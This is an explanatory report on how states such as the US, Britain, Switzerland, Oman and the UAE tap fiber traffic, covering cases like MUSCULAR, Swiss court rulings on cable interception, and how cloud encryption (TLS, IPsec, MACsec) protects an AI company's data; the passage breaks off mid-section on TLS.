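Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before the new Congress takes office in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. According to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Warner and Representative Jim Himes, favour renewal in this session, while Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without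 major reforms. On 18 November, negotiators from the two chambers had not settled whether the defense bill would include Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still treated the question as open on 4 December.

The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). Opponents mainly want agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. This rule would not help a foreign company, because it covers only searches about Americans. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would help more, because it would also narrow the definition of a provider.

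### A foreign company's traffic under the scan

A foreign AI company might rent servers in Virginia to serve customers in its home country. All traffic between the servers and those customers has one end abroad, so it would normally pass the first screen on any circuit the NSA monitors. Traffic between Virginia and the company's other servers in Oregon should fail that screen, unless it travels through another country.

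The NSA may keep the traffic that passes only if it also matches a selector. A match would usually occur because a customer or employee abroad is a target. The company itself could also be a target, because ODNI's definition includes groups and entities. A company incorporated abroad does not count as a US person, though its American subsidiary does. None of the approved topics specifically covers commercial AI, but a state-owned laboratory could plausibly fall under "foreign governments and related entities".

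Encryption interferes with matching here, as it would at a British tap, because TLS hides a customer's email address from the equipment. It would also have prevented "about" collection, which depended on reading the text of messages. An email address is still visible if one mail server passes the message to another without encryption.

The equipment could still match internet addresses, if the rules allow them as selectors. PCLOB's examples are email addresses and phone numbers, but its definition of a selector, a specific communications facility, could also fit an internet address. Legally, every known user of a selector must be a foreigner abroad. That would rule out a server's address if the NSA knew that Americans used it too, but perhaps not the address of the company's head office. A match on that address would give the NSA the metadata of the office's connections, along with ciphertext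 that the agency may be able to keep under special rules.

The agency would do better to get the conversations from a company that holds them in readable form. A chatbot service normally has to decrypt each question before its model can answer, whereas a messaging service with end-to-end encryption has no readable messages to hand over. If an American company runs the chatbot, a PRISM directive can require it to hand over a foreign target's conversations, however well TLS protected them on the backbone.

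## MUSCULAR: the tapping of Google's and Yahoo's private links

In October 2013, Google and Yahoo learned that the NSA and GCHQ were copying traffic between their data centers under a programme codenamed MUSCULAR. The agencies did this outside the United States, on fiber that the companies had bought or leased for their own use, without telling either company. Both companies were already giving the NSA foreign targets' messages under PRISM. MUSCULAR is the closest known precedent for a state tapping the links between an AI company's data centers, because a single company ran the machines at both ends of each link.

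The Washington Post disclosed MUSCULAR on 30 October 2013 in a report by Barton Gellman and Ashkan Soltani, who used Snowden's documents and interviews with officials. The Tico Times' *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013) reprints that report.

### Where the agencies tapped the fiber

The best evidence for MUSCULAR's location is a set of slides by the NSA (2013), which leaked that year but seem to date from 2010. One slide describes the program as a "large international access located in United Kingdom" and gives July 2009 as its starting date. The NSA's equipment there first took in 10 gigabits per second, and an upgrade in May 2010 doubled that. The NSA and GCHQ worked together on what to search for, and GCHQ was due to take over full control of the systems.

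The slides also list "IP subnet promotion" as a working feature without defining it. The term probably means giving priority to traffic from chosen blocks of internet addresses, similar to the subnet rules that GCHQ's Tempora page mentions.

Google and Yahoo had data centers on four continents and constantly copied account data between them, so that a failure at one site would not lose anyone's mail. A message could therefore cross Britain even if its sender and recipient had never been there.

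Working abroad also gave the NSA more legal freedom. The Post reported that bulk collection of content on this scale would be illegal inside the United States. Overseas, the agency operated under Executive Order 12333 and could presume that anyone using a foreign data link was a foreigner. But that presumption is doubtful for a link between data centers, because the company decides where to copy a mailbox and may keep a copy in Europe for an American who has never left the country.

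### Why the links carried readable data

A Gmail user's TLS connection ended at a Google Front End, a server that has to decrypt requests from the internet before it can pass them to the right service inside Google. In 2013 the data could then travel unencrypted between Google's own machines, even between countries. A sketch in the NSA's slides shows the public internet on one side and Google's cloud on the other, with a note that encryption is "added and removed here!" and a smiley face.

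In *NSA may have tapped data on cables*, Perlroth and Markoff cited three people who knew Google's and Yahoo's systems and said that traffic between the companies' data centers was unencrypted. The companies protected the buildings with guards, heat sensors and iris scanners. Insiders told the Post that the companies had reason to think their private networks were safe too. But a private fiber strand only keeps other customers off the line, and whoever owns the ducts and splice boxes can still reach the fiber.

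Users who encrypted their own messages would have had partial protection. EFF pointed out that text encrypted with software such as OTR, a chat tool, stayed encrypted inside the companies' networks. The agencies could still have seen who was writing to whom.

### Decoding the companies' formats

GCHQ sent everything from the tap into a buffer that held three to five days of traffic. A 20-gigabit-per-second line running at full capacity carries about 216 terabytes a day, so the buffer would have needed to hold roughly 650 terabytes to 1.1 petabytes.

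The NSA had to build tools to unpack the intercepted data, because Google's and Yahoo's servers exchanged it in formats that the companies had designed for their own use. For one Yahoo format, called Narchive, the agency wrote demultiplexers, which are programs that separate a combined stream into individual items. A private format is much weaker protection than encryption because its structure repeats, so an analyst with enough samples can work out which bytes hold the sender, the date and the text.

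Filters then picked out what the NSA wanted and discarded the rest. One was meant to remove traffic from Google's web crawler, the software that collects public web pages for the search engine.

Google engineer Mike Hearn confirmed that at least some of the material was real. He had spent more than two years working on a system to keep criminals out of users' accounts, and he recognised one of the slides as showing a database record of a user login for that system, according to iTnews' *Google blocks NSA by encrypting data on fibre links*. This is strong evidence that the agencies had reached Google's internal traffic, since tapping the encrypted connection between a user and Google would not have revealed such a record.

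### 181 million records and too much old mail

According to an NSA document dated 9 January 2013, MUSCULAR had produced 181,280,466 new records in the previous 30 days, or about six million a day. The records ranged from metadata to text, audio and video. The count does not show how many people or messages were involved, because one email can produce more than one record. For about the same period, the NSA counted 14.1 billion records from the Cornish tap on Reliance's cables, roughly 78 times as many.

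GCHQ let the NSA contribute 100,000 selectors to MUSCULAR, more than twice the number then in use for PRISM. The Post doubted that even this many could account for millions of records a day. That would average about 60 records per selector per day, which is high for one email address. But GCHQ could add its own selectors, and the NSA may have kept some metadata that matched no selector, so the figures do not show how closely the agencies targeted their collection.

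The NSA's analysts complained instead that much of the material was useless to them. According to notes to a weekly update by the NSA (2013), Yahoo began moving entire email accounts between data centers in July 2012, using the Narchive format. The agency did not know why, but it considered that users might have moved or that Yahoo might be backing up foreign servers in the United States. It also could not predict which account Yahoo would move next.

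By February 2013 these transfers took up 15 of the 60 gigabytes that the site could send each day to PINWALE, the NSA's main database for the content of internet traffic. Several offices complained that the old mail was "diluting" their work. In a sample of about 10,000 messages, 11 per cent were less than 30 days old when the NSA collected them, and nearly three-fifths were more than six months old.

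Some staff wanted to keep the old mail because it showed what a target had done before the agency took an interest. It also came with attachments, which the NSA did not get when it intercepted Yahoo's webmail. The arguments against keeping it, according to the notes, were that the transfers were too unpredictable to rely on and that a FISA request for stored mail would retrieve the same data on demand. NSA staff therefore thought that FISA requests could replace this part of the tap, at least for targets they already knew about.

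The proposal was to stop forwarding the content of mail older than six months, which would free about 8.9 gigabytes a day. The mail would remain temporarily in the store at the tap, and the NSA would keep extracting its metadata. The agency had already made similar cuts. In February 2012 it began to discard address books from Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail, and it later kept only a sample of Facebook friend lists.

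The daily allocation of 60 gigabytes was less than 0.03 per cent of what a full 20-gigabit-per-second line carries in a day. The limit was therefore what the agency chose to forward and what its analysts could use. A large AI model's weights might fill a terabyte, which would have used up the allocation for about 17 days. But the buffer would have held a complete copy in the meantime, and the agency could have made room for a file it badly wanted.

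The NSA evidently valued the site, which the notes call "lucrative". The Post also saw briefing documents that credit it with important leads against hostile foreign governments. These are the agencies' own assessments, and the published documents do not describe the leads in enough detail for outsiders to check them.

### How the NSA and the companies responded

The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, called the Post's report "factually incorrect" and said "That's never happened", according to Time's *NSA Chief Denies Agency Taps Google And Yahoo*. He said the agency could tap company data centers only with a court order and had no access to Google's or Yahoo's servers. But his answer did not address the taps the Post had reported, which were on the lines between the servers.

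In a written statement, the NSA denied using the executive order to get around FISA and denied collecting vast quantities of Americans' data in this way. It said it pursued "valid foreign intelligence targets only", as quoted in The Register's *NSA, UK hacked Yahoo! and Google data center interconnects*. GCHQ, the White House and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to comment. The common reaction was that the NSA had not actually denied infiltrating the networks, as in Techdirt's *NSA Issues Non-Denial Denial Of Infiltrating Google & Yahoo's Networks*.

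The NSA (2013) issued a longer statement on 31 October. It accused recent articles of misstating facts, without saying which, and mentioned neither Google nor Yahoo. It said it collects foreign targets' communications "irrespective of the provider that carries them", and looks for them on links likely to contain its selectors. This is closer to a justification of tapping the companies' links than a denial.

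Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, said that the company was "outraged" and that it gave no government access to its systems. In September, before the Post's report, Google's vice president for security engineering, Eric Grosse, had announced that the company was racing to encrypt the links between its data centers and called the situation an arms race. In early November Hearn wrote that all the traffic shown in the slides was now encrypted and that the agencies' work on understanding it was "ruined".

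Yahoo was slower, and had announced no plan to encrypt its links when the Post's report appeared. At first it said only that it had not given any agency access to its data centers. On 18 November it promised to encrypt all data moving between them (Miller 2013, *Yahoo Will Encrypt All Data Moving Between its Data Centers*), with a deadline of the end of March 2014. Microsoft promised to do the same by the end of 2014, and Facebook was working on it too, according to EFF.

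### Did a carrier help?

The Post reported that an unnamed telecom operator had given the agencies secret access, but the published slides do not name an operator or explain how the agencies got to the fiber. Perlroth and Markoff wrote that suspicion had fallen on Level 3, a large American backbone company whose cables Google and Yahoo used, but that it was impossible to say for certain how the NSA had obtained the data.

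Level 3 did not directly answer when Perlroth and Markoff asked whether it had given the NSA or its partners access. It said it gave governments customer data only when compelled by the law of the country where the data was located. An earlier statement had also stressed that the company complied with the law wherever it operated, and Techdirt's *Was Level 3 The Weak Link* took this as a hint that it was under a legal gag. This is weak evidence, because a carrier that had done nothing could have issued the same statement. Verizon's chief executive, Lowell McAdam, said in September 2013 that gag orders limited what his company could say.

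The agencies may have gained access to the fiber in at least three ways: a carrier obeyed a British warrant, a carrier helped willingly, or the agencies tapped the fiber without the carrier's knowledge. Cable & Wireless's work for GCHQ makes some form of cooperation plausible but does not show what happened here. Google's and Yahoo's data was exposed in any of these cases, because anyone who could copy the signal could read it.

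The documents also do not show how much of the data belonged to Americans, or whether the agencies kept the tap after the companies encrypted their links.

### What the large clouds encrypt now

Google now encrypts customer data throughout its networks, with listed exceptions, according to the April 2025 version of Google Cloud's account. Its 2017 policy promised encryption only outside the physical boundaries Google controlled. The connection between the front end and the service behind it, where the NSA's sketch showed a smiley face, is now encrypted too.

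Google protects this traffic with its own system, ALTS (application layer transport security). Before two services exchange data, each shows the other a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. They then agree on a key by combining a modern version of the Diffie–Hellman exchange with a method designed to resist quantum computers, for which ALTS supports ML-KEM. The services use this key to encrypt the data and detect changes to it.

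Encrypting so much traffic in software used a lot of processing power, about 0.7 per cent of Google's total, according to *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source* (Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh, 2022). Google wanted its network cards to do the work instead, but found the existing standards unsuitable. TLS does not cover every type of traffic. Cards running IPsec would have to store the encryption details of every connection. Ten million connections would take about 5 gigabytes, far more than an affordable card can hold.

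Google therefore designed PSP, a protocol that gives each connection its own key without requiring the receiving network card to store them all. Each packet carries an index number, which the card combines with its own master key to compute the connection's key. ALTS uses PSP within and between data centers wherever suitable cards are available. By 2022, PSP was saving Google 0.5 per cent of its processing power.

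PSP leaves the original internet addresses at the start of each packet readable, and Google can also leave part of the next header readable so that its engineers can tell which application the traffic belongs to. Someone tapping the link could read those fields too, unless another layer encrypts the whole link.

Google's account has two exceptions that matter for AI developers. The first is the high-speed connections between chips inside its AI supercomputers, called ICI for Google's TPUs and NVLink for Nvidia's GPUs. Google treats these as separate networks and does not say in this account whether it encrypts them. They run inside the data center, so a tap at a carrier exchange could not reach them, though someone with access to the building might. The second is connections to virtual machines (rented shares of a server) through external IP addresses. Google does not encrypt these automatically,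 even in some cases where the traffic stays on its own network, so the customer has to add TLS or similar encryption.

Microsoft uses MACsec, which encrypts the traffic on a link between two network devices. According to Microsoft's *Define network encryption requirements*, its network hardware applies MACsec whenever traffic between data centers leaves physical boundaries Microsoft controls. Customers who also want encryption between their virtual machines can turn on a separate feature.

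*Data protection in Amazon EC2*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, states that the company encrypts all data crossing between its regions at the physical layer, the one closest to the fiber, before the data leaves its secured facilities. Amazon also encrypts all traffic between availability zones, the separate groups of data centers within a region. It automatically encrypts traffic between individual servers in the same region only for certain server types, including several with recent AI chips, such as P6-B200 and Trn2. This does not cover traffic that passes through a load balancer.

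If the companies' descriptions of their own practice are accurate, a tap like MUSCULAR on the lines between their data centers would now collect ciphertext. All three companies encrypt the traffic before it reaches a carrier, so the carrier would have no key to hand over.

### Customers' private circuits and the newer clouds

The line between a customer's own site and the cloud is often less protected. Google's account does not cover these lines, and refers customers who want encryption to IPsec or MACsec. Microsoft states that traffic over ExpressRoute, its private connection service, is unencrypted by default. A customer that assumes such a circuit is safe because it is private makes the same mistake Google and Yahoo made.

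Customers can encrypt ExpressRoute with MACsec only if they buy the version that connects their equipment directly to Microsoft's. Even then, MACsec is off until the customer turns it on and supplies a key. If the keys at the two ends do not match, the connection fails instead of sending unencrypted data. Customers who get their circuit through another provider can run IPsec over their circuit instead.

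AI developers also rent from newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, such as CoreWeave. These newer companies may not handle traffic between their own sites the way Google, Microsoft and Amazon do. A developer has to ask each provider whether it encrypts those lines by default, and whether the provider or its carrier holds the keys.

The large cloud providers' documents do show the risk in one plausible arrangement, where a developer trains a model at a newer provider but stores its data with Microsoft. An ExpressRoute circuit between the two is unencrypted by default. Training data and weights would cross the carrier's fiber in readable form, as Yahoo's mail archives did in 2012, unless the developer adds IPsec or MACsec or the program sending the files uses TLS.

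## State access through carriers in Switzerland, Oman and the Gulf

When the Swiss intelligence service has an order for a customer's traffic, Swiss law requires the carrier to remove any encryption it applied and hand over a copy. The carrier can do this because it holds the key. Few host states publish a rule this explicit. In Oman and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), most public knowledge of access through carriers comes from leaks, company disclosures and an occasional public dispute. Switzerland's rules protect some people's traffic much more than others', although a foreign company might prefer Switzerland because its rules are published.

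### Who orders a tap in Switzerland

Switzerland has no coast, so fiber from neighbouring countries joins the domestic network at inland exchanges and data centers. The country's Intelligence Service Act, the *Nachrichtendienstgesetz*, lets the Federal Intelligence Service (NDB in German) have cross-border signals copied to learn about events abroad that matter to Swiss security. The permitted subjects include terrorism, weapons proliferation, foreign espionage and cyberattacks.

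The NDB must apply to the Federal Administrative Court for each order. The application describes the task, explains why it is necessary, and lists the carriers that will have to deliver signals and the categories of search terms. The court approves these categories but not the individual terms. If the court approves, the defence minister must also release the order, after consulting the foreign and justice ministers. An approval lasts up to six months, and the court can extend it by up to three months at a time.

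The Swiss defence ministry, VBS, acknowledges in a fact sheet that cable interception works only if Swiss providers take part. The Act therefore compels them to supply technical details, deliver the signals, keep the order secret and let the army's technicians into the rooms where the equipment has to go. The state compensates them based on the cost of delivery.

A carrier must remove only the encryption it added itself. Suppose the engineer's one-gigabyte file leaves a Swiss data center on an encrypted wavelength that a carrier sells as a service. If the sending program used TLS, the army still receives ciphertext after the carrier removes its own layer. If the company relied on the carrier's encryption alone, the army receives a readable file.

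### From the copy to the analyst

The army's Cyber and Electromagnetic Actions service (CEA) runs the taps and filters what they collect. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's German-language judgment, *Urteil vom 19. November 2025* (2025), summarises the NDB's filings on the process. The NDB first identifies which carriers have relevant foreign traffic, partly by locating internet addresses. Each chosen carrier then gives the CEA a copy of its signals. Software reassembles the packets, where possible, into emails, voice messages, documents and images, and searches the text for selectors.

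The NDB told the court that selectors are specific names, suspects' phone numbers, or order numbers of particular goods with both civil and military uses, not general words such as "bomb". A CEA analyst checks each match for relevance, anonymises the names of people and organisations in Switzerland, and passes the result to the NDB. Information that points to a concrete threat to Switzerland's internal security goes to the NDB unaltered.

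Well under 0.1 per cent of the collected data gets past the automatic search, according to the NDB. On a full 10-gigabit link, 0.1 per cent would still be 108 gigabytes a day.

The CEA must destroy irrelevant data as soon as possible. It must delete all captured content when the order ends or 18 months after capture, whichever comes first. It can keep metadata for up to five years. An order initially lasts six months, so the 18-month limit matters only after four full extensions. These are legal maximums, but they are far longer than Tempora's storage periods.

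Cable interception requires the CEA to capture and store large amounts of data. AB-ND (2025), the independent authority that oversees the Swiss intelligence services, sees a risk that the CEA may therefore store data that it has no legal basis to keep or that has nothing to do with the order. AB-ND put the CEA's storage and sorting on its 2025 audit plan to find out whether they reduce that risk.

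### What the service can read, and whose traffic it is

In August 2022 the NDB told the court that most data traffic in Switzerland, the rest of Europe and the United States is encrypted, that it cannot access the content of this traffic, and that only the metadata is stored. Intelligence services rarely state this limit so plainly. The NDB had an interest in making the programme look limited, but if its statement is accurate, the Swiss were storing endpoints and times in 2022, not ciphertext. For a data center, that could amount to years of records about who connects to it.

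The Act bars the use of messages whose sender and recipient are both in Switzerland. The campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft and the journalists and lawyer who sued alongside it argued that the CEA often cannot identify these messages, because an internet address shows where a server is rather than where a person is. The NDB had given a Google search as an example of traffic that stays in Switzerland. The group looked up the address in the example and placed the server in the United States.

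The same difficulty affects AI services. If a person in Zurich asks a chatbot running in Ireland a question, the traffic crosses the border, even though the user may think of the question as a private note made at home. If the model runs in a Swiss data center, the exchange is domestic, and the CEA must delete it once the agency recognises this. The data center's foreign customers do not have that protection.

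### The ruling published in December 2025

Digitale Gesellschaft and seven individuals asked the NDB in August 2017 to stop radio and cable interception. The Federal Administrative Court dismissed their case in 2019 because interception affected them no more than anyone else. The Federal Supreme Court overturned that ruling in December 2020. It reasoned that people who cannot find out about secret measures cannot challenge them one by one, so they must be able to have the whole system reviewed.

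The lower court then examined how the system works in practice. It sent questionnaires to the agencies, their overseers, and its own judges who approve the interception orders. The NDB delivered 22 confidential or secret documents by hand.

The court decided the case on 19 November 2025 and published the result on 2 December. It applied the tests from the European court's *Big Brother Watch* judgment, and Switzerland passed two of them. The law makes it sufficiently foreseeable when the state may intercept, and an independent court approves each order in advance, which Britain's old system lacked. The failures, as listed in the Federal Administrative Court's *Bulk interception of cross-border communication is not compatible with fundamental rights* (2025), were these:

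- The law does not ensure that the NDB processes only relevant and accurate data.
- It does not protect journalists' sources or other privileged communications, such as those between lawyers and clients.
- It does not guarantee sufficiently effective supervision of the collection.
- People affected have no effective way to have the surveillance reviewed afterwards.

The court concluded that the interception unjustifiably interfered with the applicants' rights and should in principle stop. But Parliament was already revising the Act, and the court considered the interception important for intelligence, so it gave lawmakers five years to correct the system. If the system is still deficient after that, the NDB must end the interception.

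During the five years, the NDB may go on copying the applicants' traffic under rules that the court has found unlawful. Digitale Gesellschaft wants the interception to end now. Its *Die Funk- und Kabelaufklärung lässt sich nicht grundrechtskonform ausgestalten* (2026) argues that no redesign could make the interception compatible with fundamental rights. The court, however, treated the defects as ones that legislation could repair, and the European court also accepts bulk interception in principle.

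### The government's repair

The NDB accepted the judgment in January 2026, according to *Bundesrat will Gerichtsurteil zur Kabelaufklärung rasch umsetzen* (2025), an article in the Swiss trade publication Netzwoche that its editors later updated. At the time, the government expected to make the changes in a separate bill to avoid delaying two other packages of amendments to the Act.

By June the drafting had gone faster than expected. Hediger reported in *Umsetzung des Urteils zur Funk- und Kabelaufklärung beschleunigt* that the government would put the new interception rules to Parliament with the second package, which deals mainly with cyber threats. The government planned to open a public consultation in October 2026. In Switzerland a consultation comes before the bill goes to Parliament, so the rules that failed in court are likely to stay in force for some time.

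The first package is further along, and it extends the NDB's powers. The Nationalrat's *Bundesgesetz über den Nachrichtendienst* (2026) records that a minority in the National Council, the lower house, moved to send it back to the government with instructions to delete the cable-interception provisions and give up the use of stored data. The house approved the bill in June without sending it back. La Télé's *Le Conseil des Etats refuse la surveillance des activités politiques* (2026) reported that the upper house also approved it, on 16 September by 42 votes to 1, but refused to let the NDB monitor political activities. Given these majorities, Parliament seems much more likely to repair cable interception than to abolish it.

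### What a carrier can contest, and what a target can find out

One Swiss internet exchange operator tried to resist before any tap was in place. Its exchange is a set of switches in several data centers through which Swiss and foreign networks pass traffic to one another. The army had been in contact with the company since May 2022 about tapping the exchange. In September 2023 the CEA ordered the company to fill in a technical questionnaire within 15 working days and warned that refusal was a criminal offence.

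The exchange argued that the law covers only cross-border signals. All its equipment was in Switzerland, and the cables connecting its customers belonged to those customers. It also said it could not deliver signals without opening its devices, which would then shut down for security reasons.

The Bundesverwaltungsgericht ruled against the company in its *Urteil vom 29. Juli 2026* (2026), holding that any telecom provider using cables must answer such questions, even if nobody has yet established that it carries cross-border signals. The court reasoned that the army would otherwise have no way to find out. It left open whether the army could lawfully or practically tap the exchange. The company had 30 days to appeal to the Federal Supreme Court.

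The judgment defines a telecom provider as a company that transmits information for others. An AI company that carries only its own data between its own sites would probably fall outside this definition. The order would then go to the company's carrier or exchange, which must keep the order secret.

The NDB does not have to tell the company either. The Act's section on cable interception adopts the approval procedure for other secret measures, but not the article that requires the NDB to notify people afterwards. Anyone who wants to know has to ask, and the answer may contain little, as Digitale Gesellschaft found.

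In 2018 the NDB reported that none of the applicants appeared in the relevant intelligence database in connection with an interception order. Digitale Gesellschaft made another request in August 2025, this time about the data the army holds. The army's cyber command issued its decision on 31 July 2026 (Kommando Cyber, 2026). According to the group's *Mit langem Atem gegen die Massenüberwachung* (2026), the CEA admitted that a search for the group's data had produced "hits", deleted the records and refused to disclose them. The group is taking the refusal to court.

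The two answers are compatible because the NDB's database holds only the small part of the traffic that the CEA forwards. The army can therefore store an organisation's messages even if the organisation does not appear in the NDB's files.

### Denmark and the Netherlands

In May 2021, the Danish broadcaster DR and several European partners reported that the NSA had used a joint cable-tapping arrangement with Denmark's military intelligence service to spy on politicians in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway between 2012 and 2014. The reported targets included Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor. DR relied on sources who knew of a secret internal investigation that the Danish service had completed in 2015.

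An earlier DR report, from November 2020, is more relevant to companies. DR's sources said the NSA had also used its selectors to search the Danish cables for information on the aircraft makers Saab and Eurofighter, while Denmark was choosing a new fighter jet and an American model was in the running. A commission of judges cleared the Danish service of the main accusations against it in December 2021, but the commission's full report is secret, so outsiders cannot check what it found about the NSA's searches.

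Danish law would not have helped those firms much, because the independent board that oversees the military intelligence service mainly reviews how the service handles information about people and organisations resident in Denmark.

The Netherlands relies more on independent review. Under its 2017 intelligence act, a review board must approve cable interception in advance, and a separate committee supervises it afterwards. A temporary act in force since July 2024 loosened some of the advance checks for investigations into countries with offensive cyber programmes. In exchange, the committee gained the power to halt operations in progress. The temporary act lasts four years, so Dutch lawmakers must decide again how to balance these checks and powers before mid-2028. People of any nationality may complain to the committee, though a foreign firm would first need some reason to suspect a tap.

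### Vodafone's disclosure of direct access

In all these European systems, the state has to ask the carrier for a copy. However, Vodafone's first report on law-enforcement demands, published in June 2014 and covering 29 countries, stated that in a small number of them the law required the authorities to have their own permanent link into the operator's network. Vodafone received no interception demands there because the agencies could collect communications without its involvement. The Guardian put the number of such countries at about six.

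Vodafone did not name the countries where agencies have direct access, but it did list countries, including Egypt, Qatar and Turkey, where the law prohibited it from disclosing information about interception. A ban on disclosure is not evidence of direct access, so treating these as direct-access countries overstates Vodafone's claim. The company called on governments to end direct access, arguing that a formal demand at least lets someone outside the agency check that it is legal.

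Other carriers later described the same practice. The Nordic company Telia said that authorities in some of its markets had real-time access without making requests, and that it could not count instances of access it did not see. Millicom, which operates in Latin America, described direct access in countries including Honduras and Colombia. In 2021 the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, investors and civil-society groups, called on governments to be more open about such arrangements.

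These disclosures are good evidence because the companies had commercial reasons to stay silent. However, they mostly concern phone networks and customers' accounts, and a link into a mobile network does not automatically give the state the traffic on a leased international fiber. Still, a carrier in such a country may be unable to tell a data-center customer about a tap, because it does not know when the state is collecting.

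### The reported British station in Oman

Oman lies at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, and cables that serve the Gulf states pass its coast. On 3 June 2014 The Register published a report by Duncan Campbell, a British journalist who had written about GCHQ since the 1970s. He wrote that a GCHQ station at Seeb, near Muscat, tapped undersea cables running through the Strait of Hormuz. He said the station's programme was codenamed CIRCUIT and the station was one of three GCHQ sites in Oman.

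Campbell attributed the information to documents Snowden had copied and newspapers had withheld. The Independent had reported in August 2013 that Britain ran a secret internet-monitoring base in the Middle East, but did not name the country. Snowden denied being the newspaper's source and suggested that the British government had itself leaked the story.

GCHQ's Tempora page lists a processing center that appears to be in Oman, so a British cable operation there is likely. Campbell's report is the main source for the location at Seeb and the codenames.

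The arrangement gives two governments a chance to copy the same traffic. Oman controls the territory and owns most of Omantel, the national carrier, while Britain reportedly ran the equipment. It is not publicly known what Omani companies were told, whether Oman received any of the results, or whether the station still operates. A company that assesses only its host state's intentions could overlook a foreign agency working there with the host's permission.

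### The Emirates' carriers and the Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE matters more to AI companies because one of the largest planned AI sites is there. In May 2025 the Emirati and American governments announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The local company G42 is building its first large part, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser.

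The UAE's federal government holds controlling stakes in both national carriers through its investment fund, the Emirates Investment Authority, which owns 60 per cent of e& (formerly Etisalat) and just over half of du. Both operate under licences from the federal telecoms regulator. State ownership makes the carriers less likely to refuse to cooperate, though it is not evidence that either has tapped a data center.

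The constitution guarantees the secrecy of communications, subject to the law, and prosecutors can authorise interception in criminal cases. The rules for the state security service are much less public than the Swiss rules. The UAE's 2021 data-protection law does not apply to personal data held by security authorities.

Two disputes over BlackBerry phones show how the UAE and the carrier Etisalat have responded to encryption. In July 2009 Etisalat sent its BlackBerry customers what it called a performance update. The phones' maker, Research In Motion, said the software was designed for surveillance and told customers how to remove it. The following year the UAE's regulator threatened to suspend BlackBerry's messaging, email and browsing services because their encrypted data went to servers abroad, beyond its reach. It dropped the threat in October 2010, days before the deadline, saying the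 services now complied with its rules. Neither side published the terms.

In the first case the carrier bypassed the encryption by reaching the phones, and in the second the regulator pressured the company that controlled the service. Both cases suggest that encryption on the line frustrated the authorities, and they show that a host state can turn to methods other than a passive tap.

Undersea cables reach the UAE mainly at Fujairah, on the coast outside the Strait of Hormuz. Traffic between the campus and other continents would probably run over land fiber from Abu Dhabi to a landing station in Fujairah, or through a neighbouring country. The campus announcements do not describe the routes or name the fiber's owners.

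The security terms that governments have announced concern the chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the export to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, subject to security and reporting requirements. The announcement does not mention encryption on the lines, who holds the keys, or who may enter the rooms where the fiber leaves the site. Private contracts may well cover these points. If OpenAI and Oracle encrypt all traffic on machines they control, the ownership of e& and du matters much less for the confidentiality of the content, though the carriers would still see the volume and timing of traffic.

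### Whom the safeguards cover

| Host state | Whom the rules favour | Could a foreign firm learn of a tap? | Could it challenge one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Swiss people and companies | Not from the carrier, and the NDB need not notify it | It could seek a review of the system, but the court found the present remedy ineffective |
| Denmark | Residents of Denmark | Unlikely | Few options under national law |
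| Netherlands | No nationality is singled out in the advance review | Unlikely | It can complain to the oversight committee |
| Oman | Unclear | No known route | No known route |
| UAE | Unclear for state security | No known route | No known route |

The Swiss Act forbids using details about Swiss people or companies as search terms, but does not extend this protection to foreigners. An AI company's Swiss subsidiary would be protected, but its foreign parent would not, so the CEA could search for the parent's name if an approved order covered that category. Section 702 makes a similar distinction in American law.

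European human-rights law is less restrictive about who can complain. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that people living outside Britain could complain about interception in Britain. Organisations can complain too, and a Swedish foundation, Centrum för rättvisa, won a case against Sweden's bulk interception on the same day as the *Big Brother Watch* ruling. A foreign AI company should therefore be able to rely on the European Convention on Human Rights against Switzerland, Denmark or the Netherlands, but not against Oman or the UAE, which are not parties to it.

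The company would normally have to go through the national courts first. Digitale Gesellschaft needed more than eight years to get its ruling in Switzerland, and the taps may keep running for another five.

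## What MACsec, IPsec, TLS and optical encryption each hide

A foreign company may have little legal protection against a tap, but it can encrypt what it sends. The main methods are TLS, IPsec, MACsec and encryption of the optical signal. All four can use AES with a 256-bit key, and there is no publicly known practical way to read AES ciphertext without the key. The methods differ in how much of each packet they encrypt and in which machine decrypts it.

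### One packet without encryption

MACsec, IPsec, TLS and optical encryption each encrypt what lies inside their own layer and leave everything outside it readable. Several headers surround the data in a packet. The innermost normally comes from TCP, which numbers the bytes so that the receiver can put them in order. Around it is the internet (IP) header, with the addresses of the two computers. The outermost is the Ethernet header, with the hardware addresses of the devices at each end of the current link. Optical equipment then packs these complete units, called frames, into the signal on the fiber.

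Suppose one packet carries 1,000 bytes of the engineer's one-gigabyte file. TCP and IP add at least 20 bytes each and Ethernet adds 14, so the frame has at least 1,054 bytes, not counting a short checksum. If nobody encrypts the frame, a passive tap records all of it, and the tap's operator can rebuild the file from a million such frames.

### TLS: the file, but not the addresses

TLS runs on top of TCP, so it encrypts only the data that TCP carries, not the TCP header. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2018) defines the current version, and *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (RFC Editor, 2026) announced a revised text that July.

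In TLS 1.3, the client opens the connection with an unencrypted message called the ClientHello, which normally contains its half of a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The server replies with its half. Both sides then compute the keys and encrypt the rest of the handshake, including the certificate that proves the server's identity. TLS 1.2 sent that certificate unencrypted. The Diffie–Hellman exchange provides forward secrecy, but connections that rely only on a previously shared key don't have it.

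One server often hosts many sites, so the TLS ClientHello usually includes the name of the requested site, such as upload.example.com. A tap can read and record that name before any encrypted data is sent.

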